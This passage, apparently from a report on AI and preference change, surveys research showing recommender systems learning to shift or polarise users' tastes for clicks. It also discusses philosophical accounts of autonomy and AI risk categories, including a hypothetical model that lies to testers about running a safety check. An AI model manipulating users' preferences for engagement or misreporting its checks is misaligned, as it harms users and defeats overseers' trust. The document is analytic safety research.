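Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers in Bob's case to make a point, but their Theorem 1 covers a wider class of problems. In these problems, the person has only two cognitive states, θ_old and θ_new, and starts in θ_old. Nothing happens by chance. The person moves to θ_new only if the system takes a particular influence action in a particular state of the world, and can never go back.

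Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step in the long run, let s₀ be the starting state of the world, and let s₁ be its state just after the influence action. Suppose that some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s₁, θ_new) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_old) > ε

where ε is a positive number and the maximum is over all policies π′ that never influence the person. Then, for every sufficiently long horizon *H*, the real-time objective creates an influence incentive.

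If a system can keep a person more satisfied, on average over the long run, by changing what they want than it ever could without changing it, then every optimal policy over a long enough horizon changes what they want.

The proof works because changing someone causes a one-time loss, while the benefit recurs at every step. If the total loss is *C* and the benefit is at least ε per step, influence produces a net gain once *H* is greater than about *C*/ε. A smaller benefit only raises that threshold. Bob doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because he recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic is similar. Converting him brings in 90 more per step against a fixed loss of 200, so it produces a net gain once *H* is above 2.2.

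However, the delay before a feed gains from changing someone's tastes can be very long. Suppose that changing a jazz lover's tastes loses the feed 50 clicks, and that afterwards she clicks on one more clip in every thousand. The feed would have to optimise over more than 50,000 clips to gain clicks overall. At 100 short clips a day, she would take more than 500 days to watch that many.

The theorem also doesn't imply that the change is bad. Someone who learns to love opera may be easier to please for the rest of her life, and an opera company's app could meet the condition by teaching her to love it. The comparison is with the best a system could do without changing the person. If better guesses would please the jazz lover as much as the band's clips please a fan, the condition fails and the theorem gives no reason to expect influence.

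### Why a shorter horizon is not a safe choice

Carroll and colleagues find two reasons for designers to keep horizons short. First, if it takes twenty videos to change someone's mind, a system whose training covers only five steps at a time cannot complete the change, so it cannot learn that the change works. Second, even when a system could change the person in time, a short horizon may leave too few steps to make up for the reward lost in changing them, as when Bob's system plans only two steps ahead.

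But a system with a short horizon also ignores the later downsides of influence. The paper's example is clickbait, which brings in more clicks today but makes readers distrust the site later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader clicks sober headlines 50% of the time and clickbait 70% of the time, but clicks only 20% of all headlines once clickbait has disappointed her. A system that counts only the next click will choose clickbait. Over ten steps, constant clickbait yields 0.7 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.5 clicks on average, while sober headlines yield 5, so a system with a horizon of ten would avoid clickbait until the last step. It would use clickbait then because lost trust could no longer reduce the clicks it counts.

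This reader has mostly learned something about the site, so the example shows a changed belief more than a changed preference. It still proves that a system with the shortest possible horizon can have an influence incentive. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Lengthening the horizon can also replace one kind of influence with another. A feed optimised for next month's visits as well as today's may drop clickbait but then have enough time to build a compulsive habit, which takes many sessions. Carroll and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical case, and they also work through a numerical example. Influence gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on as the effect wears off, while doing nothing gives 1 per step. Influence gives the higher total only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A designer who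 tried horizons of 5 and 20 would find nothing wrong with either, and might then compromise on 10, a horizon at which the system does better by influencing the user.

### Hidden incentives and user tampering

Two earlier papers showed in simulations that learning algorithms can find such strategies on their own. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can become more accurate by getting better at prediction, by changing people's interests so that they are easier to predict, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. The paper uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change a system causes in its own data.

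Krueger and colleagues distinguish between whether an incentive is present and whether it affects what a system learns. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is hidden if the system would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited training, for example because training never connects an action with its later results. Many engineers rely on the incentive staying hidden, often without knowing it, when they train a feed only on the next click.

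To test whether training a program only on its present reward reliably makes it ignore future rewards, the team used a game in which the program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting earns half a point more now but loses a full point at the next step. A program trained only on its present reward should defect, and with ordinary training nearly all of them did. The team then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the programs now learned to cooperate, although each was still training only on its present reward. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better at later steps, so the outer loop tended to keep and duplicate them.

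A similar effect appeared in a simulated news feed. Showing an article on some topic made simulated readers more interested in that topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. The outer loop made the feed accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further, and after a few hundred steps typically only one type of reader was left. The extra drift appeared only in feeds that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate feeds with the outer loop caused less drift than those without it, which suggests that a system has to be fairly good at its task before it can exploit its influence on people.

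*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses a causal diagram to study feeds designed to plan ahead. A recommendation affects what the user clicks now, which is the intended route to reward. It may also affect her interests, which affect what she clicks later. User tampering is learnable if the system can raise its expected reward by this second route. A system exploits it if its policy differs from the one it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on anyone's interests.

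User tampering is narrower than an influence incentive because the change in the user must be a means to more reward, not a side effect. It also differs from reward tampering, in which a system interferes with how its own reward is calculated. In user tampering, the click count stays accurate. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most remedies for reward tampering fail here for that reason.

In their simulation, a feed recommends 30 articles to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five simulated users is on the strong left and starts by clicking 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Based on studies of social media, the researchers built in a polarising effect that makes users more likely to click articles from their own side after seeing articles from the opposing side, up to a limit of 75%. They trained the feed with Q-learning, a standard method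 that estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action.

With the left-wing users, the feed spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side they were on. Then it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. Once these had polarised them, it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. This could produce more clicks overall. Showing only left-wing articles to the user on the strong left would get about 12 clicks. If ten right-wing articles were enough to polarise her to the limit, they would get one click and the remaining twenty left-wing articles would get 15, for a total of 16. The feed learned to exploit this effect on every user except the centrist.

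It did this using only records of recent clicks, with no representation of political opinion. The researchers had written the polarising effect into the simulation, just as Krueger and colleagues had written in the drift of interests, so neither paper is evidence of how easily real people change. But both are good evidence that algorithms will learn to change people if doing so improves their score.

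Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that designers should estimate how a recommender is likely to shift users' preferences before deploying it. They reason that every recommender affects its users somehow, so choosing one to deploy also means choosing how to influence them.

### How far ahead deployed systems really plan

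A sceptic can accept all of this but deny that it describes existing products, because Bob's case and Theorem 1 both concern systems that maximise a total over many steps. Carroll and colleagues report in their 2024 paper that most deployed recommenders optimise only for the short term, and that standard RLHF generally optimises only the next reply. A feed that ranks clips by the chance of an immediate click is not rewarded for giving a user a taste that leads to more clicks later.

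This is a strong objection to the claim that today's feeds carry out something like long-term plans to remake their users. It is a weaker reason to think feeds are harmless, both because of clickbait and because it is often hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimising.

In 2016, YouTube's software chose each video by how long it expected the whole viewing session to last. It made one choice at a time, but the length of the session depended on everything that came afterwards, including its own later recommendations. Suppose that sessions in the first logs are longer after an interview with a band than after a live clip, so the software starts to recommend more interviews. When engineers retrain it on the new logs, its predictions reflect what now tends to follow an interview, such as album rankings that fans watch to the end. The software adjusts its choices again, and engineers retrain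 it again.

Carroll and colleagues point out that this cycle has the same structure as policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. Each retraining evaluates the current policy, and each switch to the highest-scoring videos improves it. If the predictions are accurate enough, the feed eventually reaches the same policy as a system designed to plan ahead. Its planning horizon is the period covered by the longest-term measure it predicts. That is one evening if the measure is session length, or three months if it is whether a subscriber will still be paying three months from now.

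Real feeds only approximate this. Predictions of distant results are noisy, audiences and videos keep changing, and platforms filter and reorder their lists to add variety. Carroll and colleagues say nobody has yet studied how much these factors reduce a system's influence.

The outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggests another way that systems could end up optimised over long horizons. Companies commonly run several versions of a product side by side and keep the one with the best figures. If they compare the versions by how many users are still active after a month, they may select one that changes people's tastes, even if every version was trained only on the next click. Human selection is much slower than the outer loop in the experiments, which made replacements every few steps, so its effect is probably weaker.

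Some platforms have also openly begun to use methods that plan ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook and others have started to use reinforcement learning in their recommendations, and that published trials of the method on news found large gains in engagement. Such gains could come from better guesses about what readers like, from changes in what readers like, or from the departure of readers who were hard to please. A company that looks only at total engagement can't tell these causes apart.

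## When a changed preference is still one's own

Most people side with Bob as he was before the conspiracy videos, and many side with Diana as she is after exercising, although the formal model gives both cases the same numbers. Software caused both changes, so its influence alone cannot explain why only Bob's new preference would not be his own. Everyone's preferences have outside causes, such as parents, friends, advertisements and luck. John Christman writes in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that "no person is self-made", and if an outside cause were enough to make a preference foreign, nobody would have any preferences of their own.

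Something more specific must be wrong in the bad cases. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* describes two explanations of why a brainwashed person seems unfree: she lacks ultimate control over what she does, or brainwashing has damaged the mental capacities people use to govern themselves. The first doesn't separate good cases from bad ones, because someone who learned to love opera from her father had no ultimate control over that either. The second might, but only if philosophers can say which capacities matter and what damages them.

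### Three people who came to love jazz

*The Value Change Problem*, an essay series on AI and human values, describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel dozes off at a jazz concert with a friend who loves the music. Suspecting that he is missing something, he spends several weeks listening closely to jazz and going to more concerts. He struggles to pay attention at first but eventually loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion, including psychological techniques and drugs, to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system shows Finley many videos about its joys. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about jazz.

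Even if all three now like the same records equally and would say so with equal conviction, most people would still think something went wrong in Elsa's case and not in Daniel's. They can't be objecting to the taste for jazz itself, since Daniel has it too. An account of autonomy should explain this difference and, ideally, also settle Finley's case.

### Wanting to have the preference

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* is about people's attitudes to their own desires. As a Pomona College course page defines its terms, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves the person to act. Frankfurt imagines a doctor with a second-order desire but no matching volition, who wants to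 feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients but doesn't want to take the drug.

Frankfurt also compares three drug addicts. The first wants the drug but wants not to act on that desire, so when he gives in, he can say that a force other than his own made him take it. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never considered which of his desires he wants to act on. The third cannot help craving the drug but is delighted to crave it, and Frankfurt concludes that he takes it of his own free will.

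Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, similarly holds that a person is autonomous only if he identifies with the influences that motivate him and came to do so through a process that meets certain procedural constraints. It isn't clear what identifying with a desire involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out that it must involve more than acknowledging the desire, since people acknowledge their addictions, but can't require approving of it, since people don't fully approve of many traits that are authentically theirs. Dworkin's 1988 book instead requires the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones.

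Daniel passes this test easily because he wanted to like jazz before he did. Finley probably passes as well, since most people are glad to have a new enthusiasm. Unfortunately, Elsa also passes if the test is only whether she endorses her taste. She belongs to a group that venerates jazz, so she is proud to love it and wants to keep loving it.

Real cults can change people in this way. Metz (2025), in *Unlearning Agency*, reports that some members come to want to stop having separate preferences. In 1994 and 1995, several men in the Heaven's Gate cult volunteered for castration because they wanted to leave human desires behind. A psychiatrist examined one man who wanted the operation and judged his wish "authentic, long-standing, and nonpsychotic". Metz thinks these men's choices were clearly impaired, but examining what the man wanted and endorsed at the time did not reveal the impairment.

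Higher-order desires can be less autonomous than first-order ones. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient desires. If the higher-order desire has authority, she becomes more autonomous by suppressing her reluctance and washing up. Friedman more plausibly sees the woman's reluctance as the part of her that her upbringing failed to train.

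Dworkin's procedural constraints would exclude Elsa's taste, because he counts coercive persuasion, hypnosis and subliminal influence among the things that undermine reflection. But according to Colburn, Dworkin admitted he had no general account of what such influences have in common. Without one, the constraints are only a list of methods that people already object to, and the list doesn't include recommender systems.

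### How the preference came about

Christman (1991) judges whether a preference is a person's own by its history. Mele quotes Christman's three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993).

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. This lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
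3. The reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman gives a good reason for looking at how a person came to have her desires. Thorough enough conditioning could give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires, and even a coherent life plan, so the coherence of her present desires doesn't prove that they are her own. Daniel meets all three conditions, but Elsa fails the second because the cult's drugs and techniques inhibit reflection.

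To judge Finley's case, one has to imagine that Finley had watched the whole process, in which the software tries a clip of a saxophonist, logs that Finley watched to the end, and queues six more. If Finley would not have objected, the first condition holds. The second is harder to apply if Finley saw most of these clips late at night, half asleep, with each one starting by itself. Tiredness and autoplay both make reflection less likely, and the condition sets no threshold for how much less is too much.

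Christman's later version of the test, as Weimer (2009) describes it in *Beyond History*, depends on whether a person would feel alienated from a preference if she reflected on it in light of how it arose. Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, applies this to software and concludes that developers should do more than observe users' behaviour. They should also give users a chance to reflect critically on their decisions, then find out whether they still endorse them. For example, a researcher could show Finley the logs and ask. This would be a big improvement on counting clicks, but Weimer suspects that the test fails in the worst cases, because a person's present psychology determines how she responds. Elsa, for example, might read a full account of the cult's methods and feel grateful rather than alienated.

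Mele's theory avoids this problem by considering how the person actually acquired the preference. Metz describes Mele's best-known example, in which someone replaces Beth's balanced preferences overnight with those of Ann, a workaholic. The two women now have the same preferences, but if Ann developed hers in the ordinary way, most people would say that only Ann's are her own. As Weimer explains, Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents* treats a preference as compelled, and so not autonomous, if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and, as a result, is practically unable to get rid of it. The bypassing doesn't count if she arranged it herself, as when a smoker asks a hypnotist to make her dislike cigarettes.

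Even a preference that someone acquired autonomously may not remain their own. Mele imagines Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin so that she can study the experience directly. She then learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she realised and judges it best to stop wanting heroin, but can't. She no longer has the desire autonomously, even though she acquired it that way.

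A preference can be someone's own even if they are unable to drop it. Martin Luther is supposed to have said of his religious convictions, "Here I stand; I can do no other," and few would infer that they were not his own. Weimer argues that people need two abilities for a preference to be their own. They must be able to recognise when new information calls for a rethink and carry it out rationally, and they must be able to act on the result. Alice lacks the second ability. Another imaginary researcher has strong willpower and a place at a clinic, but she lacks the first ability because her addiction keeps her from ever asking whether to stop. Luther would also lack the first ability if he had received reliable evidence that a translator had forged the Bible passages behind his views and had been unable to take it in.

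Surprisingly, Mele would not call Elsa's love of jazz compelled if she could leave the cult and gradually lose interest in the music. Metz's account suggests she could, since it reports that real brainwashing is slow, messy and resistible, and works better for keeping longstanding members than for making instant converts. Mele allows, however, that a preference might fail to be autonomous in other ways. Finley's taste is even less likely to count as compelled, since people can usually stop liking a kind of music.

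Given Weimer's two abilities, a better question about Finley is whether anything would prompt Finley to reconsider. People usually lose their taste for jazz after hearing other music or meeting people who find jazz tedious. A feed that shows only jazz to jazz lovers may leave Finley able to reconsider but never provide an occasion to do so. The result would be lock-in, where a system holds a person to preferences they would otherwise have outgrown.

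### The fox and the grapes

In one of Aesop's fables, a fox can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour, and stops wanting them. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls this adaptive preference formation. The fox's preference changes because he believes the grapes are out of reach, and the change happens without his noticing. Elster contrasts it with character planning, in which people deliberately adjust what they want to what they can get. A runner with a bad knee who decides to learn to enjoy swimming is planning her character. If she starts to feel that running was always boring, her change is more like the fox's.

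Elster thinks adaptive preferences undermine autonomy and character planning doesn't, but Colburn argues that Elster never finds a principled difference between them. The difference can't be that adaptive preferences form unconsciously, because people also become hungry and sleepy without deciding to, and nobody thinks this threatens their autonomy. It also can't be that character planning follows meta-preferences, because Friedman's obedient wife might unconsciously suppress her wish not to wash the dishes, in line with a meta-preference that is itself an adaptation to having few options.

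Colburn's own answer is covert influence. A preference is covertly influenced if its explanation would stop being the explanation once the person knew it. Colburn borrows an example from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. People in the audience then want ice cream, and they think they want it because ice cream is nice. Once someone tells them about the frames, they must either find their own reasons for wanting it or treat the desire as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, if the fox learned that he believes the grapes are sour only because he can't reach them, he couldn't go on believing it for that reason.

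This gives a practical test, which is to explain to the person how the preference arose and see whether it survives. Daniel already knows the explanation. Elsa says she has discovered how wonderful jazz is, but an outsider who knew about the drugs and the techniques would not mention that discovery in explaining her taste. Finley might learn that the software offered jazz because people with similar histories had watched jazz videos to the end. Finley could accept this as the reason the videos appeared and still say that the music is the reason for liking jazz. It would be different if Finley had mostly acquired a habit of watching whatever started next and mistaken it for a love of jazz.

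Elster's fox is a better match for the listener in an earlier example, whose site dropped jazz after recording that she seldom played it. If she decides months later that jazz was always rather dull, her preference has adapted to her options. Prunkl warns that software which preselects content can have this effect, and that people's tendency to favour suggestions from computers may reinforce it. The listener may be worse off than the fox, who saw the grapes, because she may not realise that jazz has gone. If she doesn't, Elster's definition does not strictly cover her, since it requires a belief that the option is unavailable.

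Colburn presents freedom from covert influence as necessary for an independent preference and leaves open whether it is sufficient. It probably isn't, since a person may know exactly how an app keeps him hooked and still be hooked. The condition may also exclude too much. Familiarity makes many songs more likeable, and people tend to attribute their liking to the song itself. If familiarity has this effect only when people don't notice it, most people's taste in music is covertly influenced. One could reply that this is true but harmless, but then the objection to Elsa's cult must involve more than hidden causes.

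### Which self should judge the change

Another approach is to ask whether the change was good for the person, but the change also affects the standard she uses to answer. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* introduces the problem with the choice of whether to take an umbrella, which depends on the chance of rain and how much a person minds getting wet. She will mind getting wet just as much when she gets home, so she can rely on her present values. Someone deciding whether to have a child may expect her values to change if she does, and it isn't clear whether she should rely on her present values, her later ones or something else.

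L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent or moving into a completely unfamiliar culture, change people fundamentally and in ways they can't imagine beforehand. A woman who has never wanted children can't decide whether to have them by picturing herself as a mother, because she doesn't know what she would then care about. Paul suggests that people can still choose such a life to discover what it is like and who they will become.

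Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes a slower kind of change, which the person largely brings about herself. An aspirant wants to appreciate something, such as fine cooking or classical music, before she is able to. Callard says the aspirant acts on proleptic reasons, which rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Daniel is an aspirant. He can't yet hear what is good about jazz, but his friend's enthusiasm gives him some evidence that there is something to hear. Callard concludes that people can acquire values rationally, guided by a partial understanding of what they are coming to value.

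Neither account fully solves the problem that Bob's case raised, which is that the earlier and later selves may judge the change differently. Callard's account partly solves it, because an aspirant already has a little of the later self's standpoint. But not every acceptable change requires such an inkling. People often acquire a taste by chance, such as when a flatmate plays a record they had no idea they might like. Paul's suggestion doesn't help when the person didn't choose the experience.

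The problem is worse when an operator chooses which self judges the change. If the later self judges, converting Bob counts as a success. But if the earlier self judges, a system could never introduce people to anything they would at first reject, and Daniel's friend should not have taken him to a second concert. This is a strong reason to look at the process that changed the person instead of comparing the two selves.

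### An argument in three premises

Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, begins an argument that applies this approach to AI. Ammann writes mostly about values, but many of the examples concern ordinary preferences. The first premise is that values are malleable. They can change by replacement, as when a meat-eater becomes a vegetarian on moral grounds, by addition, or by refinement, as when someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things decides that it also rules out misleading people in other ways. A change counts as real only if the process could have turned out differently. For example, a child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might conclude that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace.

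Ammann's main reason is that nobody starts life with a view of everything they will meet. Contraception changed people's attitudes to sex and marriage, and artificial wombs might change attitudes to parenthood. People who face something truly new have to form a stance on it, which adds to or changes what they value.

One objection is that only shallow values change, in the service of deeper ones that stay fixed. If a man wants a yellow box because he thinks it contains chocolates, and loses interest when he learns it is empty, he valued chocolate all along. Perhaps someone who comes to love poetry has similarly just found a new source of pleasure. Ammann replies that someone can always invent a deeper value that stayed the same, so the theory can accommodate any change without helping to predict it. Knowing that a man seeks pleasure doesn't help anyone guess whether he will get into jazz.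 This reply is convincing. The worry about AI would also remain if the objection were right, because even if Finley only ever wanted pleasure, it still matters to Finley whether the next ten years of evenings go to jazz or to gardening.

The second premise is that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not. Ammann uses "legitimate" much as political philosophers do when they call a government legitimate because of how it came to power, whether or not its policies are good. The main evidence for this premise is the case of the jazz lovers, whom people judge differently even though they end up with the same harmless taste. Although a sceptic could dismiss this judgement as a mere intuition, it is a very common one, and anyone who rejects it has to say that the cult did nothing wrong to Elsa as long as jazz is worth loving.

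The third premise is that AI systems can affect how people's values change, and will become better at it. The simulated feeds described earlier illustrate how this could happen. The premise doesn't specify how large the effects on real people are, which only experiments can show.

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract of the argument, concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The perfect butler prevented a legitimate change by leaving his employer no occasion to outgrow detective novels.

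### Why Finley is the hard case

Ammann proposes that a change in preferences is legitimate to the extent that the person directs the process and can still slow, halt or redirect it. To use these powers well, she must also be able to question what is happening to her. The three jazz lovers compare as follows.

| | Daniel | Elsa | Finley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directing the process | He picks the records and concerts | The cult decides what happens to her | Finley can search and skip, but the software picks what comes next |
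| Questioning it | He can ask his friend what is so good about a record | The cult's techniques are designed to overcome her doubts | Finley can wonder why the videos keep coming, but may get no answer |
| Stopping it | He can stay at home | She would have to break with the group, perhaps while drugged | Finley can close the app, but has to think of doing so |

Ammann describes Finley's case as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley had no idea that jazz might be worth pursuing. Commercial incentives shaped the recommendations more than concern for Finley's tastes did, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But nobody threatened or drugged Finley, and the videos were about music that is worth hearing.

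Finley's case is hard partly because the criterion combines two conditions that usually go together: directing the process and being able to stop it. Daniel met both and Elsa met neither. Finley could have stopped the process but mostly didn't direct it. People will object to this if they think autonomy requires active choice, but not if they think it requires only the ability to stop.

It is also hard because the description leaves out facts that matter. Suppose Finley watched a few clips each lunchtime, saw a label explaining why they had appeared, and could reset the feed with one button. This is much like listening to a good radio programme. Now suppose the clips ran automatically until two in the morning, Finley had twice tried to cut down, and the reset button was five menus deep. This is closer to Alice's case. A recommender system produced the same taste in both versions, so no single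 verdict fits all tastes that come from recommender systems.

Finley's concerts and books also matter. Away from the feed, Finley can discover that live jazz is boring or develop opinions the software never encouraged. A preference with a doubtful start may become a person's own in this way. That shouldn't reassure the operator much, because the same feed may have given thousands of other people a habit they never tested anywhere else.

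Finally, the two influences respond to different things. The friend who took Daniel to a concert would probably have stopped inviting him if Daniel had started losing sleep or had lost his job because of it. A system trained on engagement responds to lost sleep only if it reduces engagement. The friend may have been keen to convert Daniel, but Daniel could influence the friend in more ways than Finley can influence the feed.

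The criterion also explains why people react differently to Bob and Diana. They tend to imagine that Diana installed the trainer herself and can switch it off, and that nobody asked Bob whether he wanted the videos. If Bob had signed up for the videos to find out what conspiracy theorists see in them, and Diana's employer had secretly installed the trainer on her phone, many people would probably reverse their judgments, even though the scores would be the same.

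However, being able to stop a change can't always be necessary for the new preference to be one's own. People can't stop being parents, and most parents' love for their children is still their own. For changes like this, the important choice comes at the start, when a person should be able to refuse and should know that the change can't be undone. Very few people who open a video app make such a choice.

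### Reflection can be shaped too

All of these accounts rely on the person's ability to reflect, and whatever changes her preferences may also change how she reflects. If her second-order desires must be authentic to make her first-order desires her own, she seems to need third-order desires to make those authentic, and so on without end.

In a later reply, Frankfurt compares reflection to checking a sum. Someone who has checked it twice can stop without being arbitrary if she is confident that another check would give the same answer. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* makes a similar point about accepting values. Frankfurt's comparison explains why ordinary people don't need infinitely many levels of approval, but it doesn't resolve Elsa's case, because she is like someone checking a sum on a faulty calculator. She is confident that further reflection would confirm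 her love of jazz, and she is right, but only because the cult has also changed how she reflects.

*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes this kind of answer, which depends on the structure of a person's desires, from the procedural kind given by Dworkin, Christman and Mele. The procedural answer is better for cases like Elsa's because it depends on the conditions under which she reflects, many of which an observer can check. These include whether she hears from people who disagree with the group, whether she gets enough sleep to think, and what would happen if she changed her mind. The regress stops because she only needs to be able to notice mistakes and act on them, and nobody has to certify her reflection at ever higher levels.

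Metz uses the term "unlearning agency" for what happens when a group trains its members to stop thinking of themselves as people who can or should make their own decisions. Restoring a hypnotised person's old preferences would repair the damage, but a former cult member may also have to relearn that she is capable of deciding for herself. A person who leaves more and more choices to software could undergo a milder version of this change, which would not show up in any list of her preferences.

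The drawback of the procedural answer is that someone must decide which conditions for reflection are good enough. Some philosophers add that an autonomous person must not live under other people's command, even by choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this risks reserving the word "autonomous" for ways of life that the theorist approves of. It is safer to test whether a person can reconsider than to test what she decides. Any such test relies on the assumption that being able to reconsider is valuable, so none will be completely neutral. A system designed to follow people's meta-preferences would have to rely on the same assumption.

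### People change each other all the time

A second objection is that ordinary social life fails these tests. People who move to a new city pick up their new friends' values without consenting. Companies teach their staff to care about promotion. Parents shape their children's values for years before the children can consent. If this is acceptable, it seems unfair to single out a video feed.

The best reply is that the criterion requires only that a person can see roughly how she is being influenced, resist it and go elsewhere, not that she consent to each influence. Friendship usually allows this. Friends can explain themselves, and they disagree with each other, so someone who finds one circle stifling can get a second opinion from another. They also change in response to her. Children can't direct or stop much of their upbringing, but we can still ask whether it leaves them able to revise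 its results as adults. This is roughly how people distinguish a religious education from indoctrination.

Some influences in ordinary life do fail the test. A closed village in which dissenters lose their livelihood shapes its members' preferences illegitimately, and so does wartime propaganda. These precedents don't excuse software that does the same thing, but a feed shouldn't be condemned merely for introducing someone to a new band. Each influence should be judged by the same questions. A feed may do better than the village, whose members have no equivalent of closing the app.

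### There may be no true preference to protect

A third objection is that talk of authentic preferences assumes a hidden true self that doesn't exist. A critic could base this on the experiments on constructed preferences, which already weaken the complaint that software overrides people's preferences.

This is a serious problem for any view on which a system should discover people's true preferences and leave them alone. It is a much smaller problem for procedural views, which aim to protect how people form preferences, whether or not they already have settled ones. Bribing jurors is wrong even though they have no verdict when the trial begins. Similarly, Finley could have no opinion of jazz and still have an interest in forming one under decent conditions.

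Even if no answer is the true one, it still matters how Finley arrives at one, because preferences have consequences whether or not they are true. An enthusiasm for jazz takes time and money, and a person who can reconsider it is better able to respond when it starts to take too much of either. Most people also have some firm preferences, for instance about their children, their health or how others may treat them, and a new taste can conflict with these. The less settled a preference is, the more the process that settles it affects the result, so evidence that people make up their preferences gives operators more responsibility for that process.

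## How this differs from accident, misuse and deception

An operator can change people's preferences illegitimately with a product that works properly and makes no false statements. This makes the problem hard to describe as accident, misuse or deception, the usual categories of AI risk. The category matters because it affects what people look for. Engineers who suspect an accident look for a fault, a security team that suspects misuse looks for a culprit, and an auditor who suspects deception checks the system's statements against the facts. With some feeds and chatbots, all of them could do their jobs well and still miss the illegitimate change in people's preferences.

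### What each term requires

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe accident risks as harms from AI systems that behave in ways their builders did not intend. Their example is a self-driving car that crashes because it misunderstands its surroundings.

They describe misuse as unethical use of AI, and say the clearest cases involve malice, such as faking a video to disrupt politics. Misuse therefore has a wide sense, any unethical use, and a narrow one, use by someone who means harm.

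Deception requires a false belief. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), definitions differ, but researchers broadly agree that a deceiver intends to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. The deceiver usually wants some advantage. The deceiver's statements can be true. A man who wants to keep a friend off a plane could tell her about real recent crashes and leave her with a false idea of the danger.

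Preference shaping can happen without accident, misuse or deception. Suppose a company announces that it trains its chatbot assistant to make people come back every day. Its managers think a daily chat is good for people. The assistant learns that users return more often when it remembers their jokes and is always available, and after a year some of them prefer its company to that of friends who are forgetful and busy. The assistant has done what its makers intended, nobody meant any harm, and the users believe nothing false about it. But it has changed what some of them want. Whether that is bad depends on how the change came about, including whether they could see it happening and cut back.

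### Four cases compared

| Case | Accident (unintended behaviour) | Misuse (someone means harm) | Deception (false belief for advantage) | Changed preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminals run a scam bot that poses as a bank and collects passwords | No, it does what they set it up to do | Yes | Yes | No, the victims still want to keep their money |
| A model lies to its testers about having run a safety check | Yes, its developer wanted honest answers | No | Yes | No |
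| A feed trained on clicks drifts into changing its users' tastes | Arguably, since the company wanted clicks and never thought about tastes | No | No, the videos are what their titles promise | Yes |
| A company openly tunes an assistant for retention, and users come to prefer it to their friends | No | No, though the company profits | No | Yes |

The usual terms describe the scam bot and the lying model well. Both systems can do great damage without changing what anyone wants. The feed and the assistant are harder to classify, though one could reasonably argue for stretching each of the three terms to cover them.

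### Poor objectives as accidents

One could call the feed's effect an accident. The company wanted people to enjoy themselves and measured enjoyment by clicks, but clicks were a poor measure of users' interests, and the feed raised them in a way nobody had wanted.

A story in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) supports this. The paper classifies large-scale harms from AI partly by what the technology's creators expected and intended. In the story, a technology company's email software suggests replies and privately explains to users why each one is a good idea. The software learns from whether users send its suggestions, and users send more of them when the explanations make them nervous, for example about offending a friend. Over several years, a large part of the population learns from the software to keep secrets and distrust each other. Its creators are sorry, and wish they had asked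 users how they felt about their email. *TASRA* classifies this harm as "worse than expected", and "accident" seems a fair word for it.

In a later story in the paper, automated tests at a company called X-corp show that it gains users by getting them to cause problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. An outside auditor can't make sense of the testing system and finds no fault. Critch and Russell call this "willful indifference". The software learned much the same kind of thing in both stories, but in this one people at the company had been warned and carried on.

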